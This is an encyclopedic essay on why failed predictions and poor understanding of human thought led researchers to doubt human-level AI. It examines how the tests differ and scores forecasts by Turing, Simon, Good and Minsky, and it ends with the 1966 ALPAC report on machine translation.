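# Failed AI predictions and poor understanding of human thought as reasons for doubting human-level AI

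## What human-level AI means and what counts as a failed prediction

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. The researchers who founded the field of AI in the 1950s wanted to build one, and some expected it within a few decades. From the 1970s to the 2010s, many of their successors stopped expecting such a machine or stopped discussing it. They commonly gave two reasons. Earlier researchers had predicted human-level AI by dates that passed without it, and nobody understood human thought and behaviour well enough to reproduce them in a machine.

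Hopes for human-level AI were high in the 1950s and 1960s. Funding and interest fell in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. By the 1990s most people in the field worked on single tasks. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that AI had "largely settled" for narrow systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not work on any other problem without substantial reprogramming. People who still wanted to build general systems adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly the original goal. In the 2010s programs that learn from data overtook hand-written ones in many areas, and in the 2020s large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, made forecasts of human-level AI common again.

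Ignorance about human thought is a much bigger obstacle to symbolic AI than to machine learning. In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge and reasoning into a program as explicit symbols and rules. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the basic method in 1950. To make a machine copy a clerk's calculations, one asks the clerk how to do them and translates the answer into instructions. To build a shop assistant this way, one would interview shop assistants and type in what they say, which would leave out any rule that nobody can state. In machine learning, the program learns from data or from trial and error, so it might still learn such a rule. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a 1987 neural network that learned to pronounce English. It took in written words and put out sound, and training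 adjusted the strengths of its internal connections to make the sound more correct.

### One job, three tests

Whether a prediction of human-level AI has come true depends on the criterion used to judge it. A retail salesperson's job is a good test case.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a test based on a party game played by teleprinter. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Modern versions mostly drop the man and woman and set a machine against a person. The interrogator could ask how to treat a customer who returns a pair of worn shoes, and a convincing answer would be enough. The players may brag as much as they like, since the interrogator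 "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test" in a 2005 article, which the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of jobs includes paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and retail salesperson. A machine working as a salesperson would have to deal with customers, take back returned shoes and put them on the right shelf. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *What is AGI?* notes that Nilsson later softened one condition. Machines need only be capable of taking over the jobs, because many jobs will vanish for other reasons, as the making of buggy whips did.

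Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A robot that matched a salesperson's work at the same wage would therefore earn credit on Nilsson's test but fall short of HLMI. Even a better and cheaper robot salesperson would not be enough, because HLMI covers every task in every job.

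One system can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran Turing's game with a person and a language model on the other end. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 what sort of person to play, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real human. But GPT-4.5 on its own cannot put a shoebox on a shelf, so it cannot do the salesperson's whole job, let alone everyone's. A 1990 prediction of human-level AI by 2025 would therefore have come true if judged by Turing's game, but failed if judged by the employment test or HLMI.

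A machine can also fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic. He called the objection very strong and answered only that it would not matter if a machine passed anyway. Failing is therefore poor evidence that a machine lacks ability, though passing may be good evidence that it has it. Without the instructions about character, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%, though the model and its knowledge were the same. Bergen thinks the game increasingly measures humanlikeness.

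Even the result of Turing's own test depends on how people run it and who the judges are. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and included the man-and-woman game as a benchmark. Only one participant mistook the model, GPT-4, for the human, and Temtsin suggested that short games explained the successes reported elsewhere. That explanation now looks incomplete. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, ran the test in Finnish, and preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three could not decide. A sample that small could hide a moderate ability to tell the two apart, but not one as strong as Temtsin found. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and those who did scored worse than chance.

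### How wording moves the verdict

The tests disagree partly because of physical tasks such as shelving a shoebox, which is hardly intellectual work and which some definitions leave out. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard and excludes motor skills and touch. It also separates human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which would need the specialised know-how of all the trades together. Even without physical tasks, the verdicts differ. GPT-5, a later model than the one that won the imitation game, scored 57% on that scale, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. Its serious weaknesses included long-term memory, which a salesperson also needs to remember customers from one day to the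 next.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. Under an economic definition, the question stayed open for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

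*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools that the term has no fixed reference point. That seems right about theory, but a forecaster only needs to name the people whom the machine must match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this for AGI. The system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine twice as expensive as the people it replaced could meet that standard and still not qualify as HLMI.

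The same label can also cover different targets. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* expands the initials as "human-level machine intelligence" and counts only cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues mix meanings, quoting the Müller and Bostrom wording when they report a result from Grace and colleagues. Here HLMI always has the meaning that Grace and colleagues gave it. Respondents to their survey, as a group, put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about machines being able to take over every *occupation* instead of every task. If those are the same event, which they very nearly are, the phrasing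 changed the forecast by about seventy years.

### Dates, conditions, impossibilities and requirements

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses "prediction" for any statement about future AI that events could prove false, which includes much more than forecasts of dates.

A dated prediction needs an event, a way of recognising the event, and a deadline. Turing supplied all three in a forecast that people often confuse with his test. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures belong to the forecast and were never the test's pass mark. GPT-4.5 without its character instructions fooled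 interrogators 36% of the time, which is above the 30% the forecast requires but too low to equal the human players. No program had met the forecast's figure by 2000, so the forecast failed, although one did about 25 years later.

Many recent forecasts give a probability instead of a definite date, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that forecast will not have failed, because it implied a 90% chance of that outcome. The only way to test such forecasts is to collect many of them and check whether the things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

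Forecasters also have to specify which stage they are predicting. A machine that can run a shoe shop may exist in a laboratory years before shops buy it, and longer still before retail employment falls. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and point out that both could be right.

Conditional predictions have no deadline. One example from Armstrong and colleagues is that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Nobody can check this until such an AI exists. A plan for building AI is also a conditional prediction, for example that if someone scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer, the result will be AI. Once the condition is met, a conditional prediction can fail as clearly as a dated one. The British statistician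 I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. About fifteen years after chess programs had overtaken the best human players, MIRI still put AGI several decades off.

A single success can refute a claim that AI will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house, a remark that MIRI traces to a magazine interview. Philosophical claims of impossibility are often much harder to test. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues object that this does not limit what a machine might *do*, so no performance could count against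 his argument. They extract a weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, though Lucas might well reject it.

Other claims concern what research must achieve first. The physicist David Deutsch has said that nobody can build an AI without a fundamental new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Such a claim fails if someone builds the machine without that understanding. But a defender can always reply afterwards that the machine is not really intelligent, or that its makers had the understanding without noticing. The claim can be checked only if its defenders define in advance what would count as the machine and what would count as the understanding. Doubting human-level AI because human thought is poorly understood combines a claim of this sort with the observation that the required understanding did not exist. Turing, however, wanted to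 allow for a machine that works even though its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how.

A prediction counts as failed if it said something would happen by a certain date and it didn't, or if it said something wouldn't happen by a certain date and it did. This includes forecasts that expected too little as well as those that expected too much.

### What people stopped believing

The claim that researchers stopped believing in human-level AI can mean at least four things: they decided it was impossible, they decided it was possible but far off, they no longer considered it respectable scientific work, or they or their funders considered it a poor use of money.

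A missed date is much stronger evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than about whether it is possible. Someone who expected it by 2000 should push the date back or trust the forecaster less. People do treat timing and possibility as separate questions. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Yet the median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065.

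Human-level AI can lose respectability and funding even while people hold both of those beliefs. A researcher may be sure that it will come but leave it out of a grant application, and a funder who agrees may still prefer a speech recogniser that works next year. In 2008 Nilsson told students that "little work is being done" toward human-level AI and asked why. He was describing how his colleagues spent their time, which is weak evidence of what they thought possible. In his 2005 article he imagined the opposite case, colleagues who strove for human-level AI but had given up on achieving it in full. They protested that his employment test was far too difficult and that "we'll never be able to automate all of those jobs!" Nilsson replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things.

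## What the founders of AI predicted, 1950 to 1972

Most of the founders' famous predictions were about particular feats, such as beating the world chess champion, and not about human-level AI. Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky made the well-known forecasts that did put a date on something close to human-level AI. Later writers have often repeated their words without the context, and one of the most famous quotations may be a journalist's invention. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the best-known predictions.

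### Turing and the Dartmouth workshop

Turing's 1950 forecast concerned only five minutes of typed conversation. In 1951 he made the much bolder claim that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", though he gave no date (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a plan for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Four men wrote it in 1955: the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the IBM computer designer Nathaniel Rochester, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They proposed a two-month study by ten men. Their working assumption was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then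 solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these if the right people worked on them together for a summer.

Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal very wrong, because every task turned out to be much harder than the organisers had claimed. That seems too harsh on the text, since the organisers did not promise to finish any of the tasks, and "a significant advance" is so vague that almost any result could count as one. But it is probably a fair verdict on what they privately hoped. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", a remark Muehlhauser found in a history of the field.

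Armstrong and colleagues also think that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available in 1955. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages, and they were used to turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that took people great skill, and nobody had much reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder for them. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes, which might have made the organisers doubt the forecast. Expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary.

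### The programs behind the optimism

The optimists could point to working programs. In the mid-1950s Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which found proofs of theorems in logic. Trying every sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so they gave the program heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but don't always work. According to Eric Normand's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the program compared its current state with the goal and picked one of a small set of operations to reduce the difference. In 1957 the three extended the idea in the General Problem Solver, which they meant to work on many kinds of problem.

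At IBM, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved with experience. This early case of machine learning weakened the standard objection that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to do. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that this cliché had "begun to wear thin". His favourite counterexample was a program that proved that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Textbooks often prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle, but the program compared the triangle with its mirror image, found that all the sides matched, and concluded that the angles matched too. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with, although it dates from antiquity.

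The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck later wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that the field's young scientists expected to find "the core of human intellectual behavior" in great chess playing. These scientists thought that a few general principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, so they could isolate the principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other things. Feigenbaum and McCorduck object that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, while many brilliant people play mediocre chess. According to another history that Muehlhauser quotes, most early researchers also expected to overcome their ignorance about human thought "within a matter of years".

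Logic, geometry and checkers all have exact rules and a clear test of success. A program's success at them is good evidence that programs can solve other problems of that kind, but much weaker evidence that they can deal with a customer returning a pair of shoes. Simon and Newell knew about this gap and thought they could see how to close it.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They said that operations research had mostly dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has an ill-structured problem, because he is "searching for words, not numbers". Simon and Newell believed that researchers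 were now learning how people solve ill-structured problems, and that computers could use the same heuristics.

Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the ones he listed. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Based on these examples and the speed of research, he made four predictions for the next ten years.

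Herbert Simon predicted in a talk that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. It won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, whereas the talk was about heuristics like those people use. An acquaintance of Simon's recalls laughing at the forecast ("I knew too much about chess") in a reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

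Another prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1967, but none did. An early candidate is the program EQP, which in 1996 proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. But a human had proposed the conjecture, and few would call it one of the great problems. AI systems have since proved important new theorems, so the prediction came true more than fifty years late.

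Simon's music prediction cannot be clearly judged right or wrong. He expected a computer to write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value", but he did not say which critics, or how many of them had to agree. He had already mentioned a competent judge who found ILLIAC's compositions aesthetically interesting, so on a loose reading the prediction was nearly true when he made it. The word "considerable" suggests a stricter reading, under which the prediction seems to have failed.

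In the full wording, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, the prediction about psychology was that most theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of ...". Conversable Economist's extract omits "about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the prediction nearly impossible to get wrong, since almost any theory is a qualitative statement. The full prediction failed. Psychologists did borrow a lot of vocabulary from computing, but *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* still describes computational modelling as undervalued, and the choice whether to use it as one of the most divisive in the field.

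According to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), only the chess prediction had come true. The theorem-proving prediction now has too, though both came true very late. In emails with Rapaport about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible if the point was to name things that computers would eventually do, but he had said ten years, and none of the four clearly came true in that time.

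The criticism began at once. Richard Bellman, a leading mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, mocked the talk in *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). He offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The joke is presumably that someone who only predicts that things will happen can always ask for more time. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised the charges against them as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one.

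None of the four predictions was about human-level AI, but the talk also contains a prediction that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon gave no date for this beyond "in a visible future". Muehlhauser thinks he probably meant the next few decades, which is plausible given the surrounding sentences, but nobody can say by what date the prediction should have come true.

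### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted predictions in the history of AI, and it is usually quoted without its context.

The sentence comes from a discussion of comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the jobs where their lead over others is greatest or their disadvantage smallest. If one machine can do the work of ten clerks or of two bulldozer drivers, and machines are scarce, a firm does best to put them in the office and leave the bulldozers to people, even though the machine is better at both jobs. Simon expected people in 1980 to keep a good deal of work for this reason. His examples were some face-to-face services, some problem solving with no set procedure, and jobs on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

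Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting HLMI, and he is right on the strict definition, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than people. Simon expected people to remain the economical choice for many tasks. But comparative advantage determines who does which job, not what machines are *able* to do, and Simon introduced the famous sentence with the word "Technologically". The sentence amounts to a prediction that by 1980 machines would pass the softened form of Nilsson's employment test, and they did not. The context shows that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment, but he was still badly wrong about the technology.

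### Good's receding date

Good left the best record of one person's forecasts because he kept publishing new ones. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. Counting from publication, his central estimate was 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989.

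His reasons were mostly about hardware and evolution. He thought that within ten years electronic parts might be small, cheap and a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought engineers could choose improvements intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful. Programs had already had some limited success. Against this, he weighed the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used. People tend to leave out a condition he attached to his guess. The 20 years applied only if anyone built such a brain in the next hundred years. He called that "odds on", meaning more likely than not, but he accepted that it could take more than a century.

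In 1962, Good named a single year, 1978. This time he argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a baby, with only the last million or so in human form. He concluded that the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only a little more again. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten.

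Good wrote in the same essay that his expectations might be wrong, and he described what machines would do if their intelligence had a ceiling. They would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought there was probably no such ceiling.

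In 1965 Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. This is a higher bar than human-level AI, but Good probably did not think it was much higher, since he had argued in 1959 that a good enough machine would quickly design better ones. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected such a machine within a few decades. Muehlhauser found the article's specific estimate, which was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

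Good's predicted dates did not move steadily later. The date he gave in 1962 is slightly earlier than the middle of his 1959 range, and his 1965 statement gives a limit rather than a best guess. But between 1962 and 1970, his expected date moved from 1978 to 1994, so the predicted wait grew from 16 years to 24. Good deserves credit for revising his estimate publicly. The revised prediction also failed, as its range ended in 2004.

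### Minsky, McCarthy and *Life* magazine

In 1961 Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but because he wrote "may", the sentence expresses optimism more than it makes a forecast. *The Mind of the Machine* reproduces an undated passage in which he wrote that it is "hard to say how close we are to this threshold".

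Minsky was much more definite in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s, when programs still could not hold a sensible conversation or fold laundry. This prediction is the best evidence that Minsky was far too optimistic, because he published it himself in his own words.

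The quotation people usually cite is more extreme and much less reliable. Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine (*Shaky, the first electronic person*, 1970) that Minsky had told him, "with quiet certitude", to expect a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A few months after it began to educate itself, it would reach genius level. Darrach reported that other researchers found this a little wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

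Minsky denied the quotation in Darrach's article. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, which report that Minsky vehemently rejected the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, and an interview published in 1997, in which Minsky said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project that the article was about, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

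The rest of the article gives no reason to trust Darrach over them. He misspelled Shakey, the robot's name, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching Shakey hurry along a corridor, inspect the rooms, and push a ramp into place to reach a block, but Raphael said his group never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also wrote that the robot was ready to explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, while the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

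In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him not to use anything Minsky would not say three times. So Minsky may have said something of the kind, perhaps to provoke. But it fits badly with other things in Darrach's article. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch.

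The quotation should not count as Minsky's prediction, but it still circulates as one. *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in the online archive Boys Who Cried AI, gives it a due date of 1978 and marks it as incorrect. Copying also introduces small errors. In *Life* the machine "will begin to educate itself", while in Muehlhauser's transcription it "will be able to".

Minsky later defended himself by saying that he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". That defence is weak too. The earliest version of McCarthy's line that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years. This was after the disappointments of the early 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project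 in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was also writing long after the event, but his account and McCarthy's remark about Dartmouth together suggest that McCarthy started out as an optimist. The range of five to 500 years was also so wide that almost nothing that happened in McCarthy's lifetime could have proved it wrong.

### The people who were not persuaded

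In 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to convert a sceptic in public, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs. Pierce gave a lecture on the limits of computers, and began by admitting that he was no expert on them. In the discussion afterwards, McCarthy accepted what Pierce had said about current uses but called his general picture "almost completely false", saying it was static and some of the practices behind it were already obsolete. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one.

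Minsky then said that, although he doubted it, it was still possible that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. (Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.) Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 could read printed letters faster than a human, given the right program. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" When Pierce died in 2002, machines could read print, but no one had built human-level AI.

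Pierce had noticed the same weakness that Bellman had joked about. People enjoy talking about future things that nobody can prove will not happen, he said, and an optimist cannot lose a bet with no deadline. Pierce was right not to be persuaded, but he said he did not know what would happen and made no prediction of his own that could have turned out right or wrong.

Claude Shannon, on the same panel, described a chart on which a friend had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed that computers resembled the brain or could think. People at one end saw computers as glorified slide rules, and those at the other thought computers were already close to thinking. The friend had put Shannon a little to the believing side of the centre, and Shannon put Pierce near the centre itself. Shannon thought that a computer could imitate only what someone could describe exactly, and that the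 computers of 1961 were badly suited to recognising patterns or exercising judgement. He suggested that those tasks might need a new kind of machine, one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and spread each function over many components. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, although they run on digital hardware and not on the new kind of computer he had in mind.

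Two years later, Shannon wrote that he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time without a breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system. He called machines outsmarting people and taking over a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". His judgement looks very good in hindsight, at least for the decades he was discussing. He had also signed the Dartmouth proposal, so not all the organisers of that summer went on to share the optimism of Simon and Minsky.

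In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers would work in close partnership, with people setting the goals and judging the results while machines did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser cites this as a more conservative view. The hedge is conservative, but Licklider planned around 1980, the same date as Simon's and within two years of Good's.

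### How typical were the optimists?

According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early publications on AI contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the question, since a researcher who thinks such a machine is a century away has little to report. If so, published forecasts overrepresent the people who expected it soon. Muehlhauser found no AI scientist of the period besides Shannon who had written a pessimistic forecast, though he did not have time for a thorough search.

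The limited evidence suggests that opinions varied widely. Good recalled that around 1950 most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. The chart Shannon described had people at both ends. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's claims at length from 1965. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, only about a quarter expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years.

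Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy founded or led the groups at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford that did much of the field's best-known work, so reporters and funders listened to them. A reader in 1967 who took their word for it would have been seriously misled, but might have avoided this by asking around. Muehlhauser guesses that he could have fallen for the hype after fewer than 15 hours of studying the subject, but that after 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this easy to believe.

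In the table, "a generation" means 25 to 30 years.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computers do well at a five-minute imitation game | 1950 | About 2000 | Failed; came true about 25 years late |
| Dartmouth proposal: a significant advance on language, concepts or problem solving | 1955 | Summer 1956 | Too vague to score |
| Simon and Newell: computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Failed; Deep Blue won in 1997 |
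| Simon and Newell: computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Failed; came true more than 50 years late |
| Simon and Newell: critics accept computer music | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed test; probably failed |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1957 | 1967 | Failed |
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1959 | About 1972–1989 | Failed, though he allowed for a wait of over a century |
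| Simon: machines can do any work that a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Failed |
| Minsky: machines "may surpass us" | 1961 | Within his lifetime | Had not happened when he died in 2016 |
| Good: machines that can design better machines | 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | 1965 | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky: artificial intelligence substantially solved | 1967 | 1992–1997 | Failed |
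| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| Darrach, quoting Minsky: average human intelligence | 1970 | 1973–1978 | Did not happen; Minsky denied saying it |

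## How missed predictions became lost confidence

The failed predictions did most of their damage by making funders lose confidence in AI research. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), explains why the field depended so heavily on a few government sponsors. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades made nothing with clear commercial potential. They therefore had to persuade rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. The biggest was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not ask them for specific results.

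Researchers who had promised too much found it hard to stop. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", a remark that Muehlhauser quotes. Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that researchers had delivered much less than they had promised DARPA, felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. The two accounts agree, though both men were looking back on a failure they had lived through.

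### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first major field to suffer from the loss of confidence. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported it for about a decade, mostly to read Russian documents. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, the sceptic whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to persuade three years earlier. Its members included an AI researcher, Alan Perlis, and two people who had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

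According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), funding for such work could be justified either as challenging research broadly relevant to an agency's mission or by the promise of early savings, better performance or an answer to a practical need. The committee decided that most of the funding had a practical motive and judged it on that basis. It found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were registered as looking for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, and the office had no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could also learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

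Machine translation did badly in this comparison. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) describes an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll that led the committee to assume that people took twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation. When readers' time was counted, a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Human editing improved the output but used up the savings. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside contractors took 65 days or more. The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, "and none is in immediate prospect".

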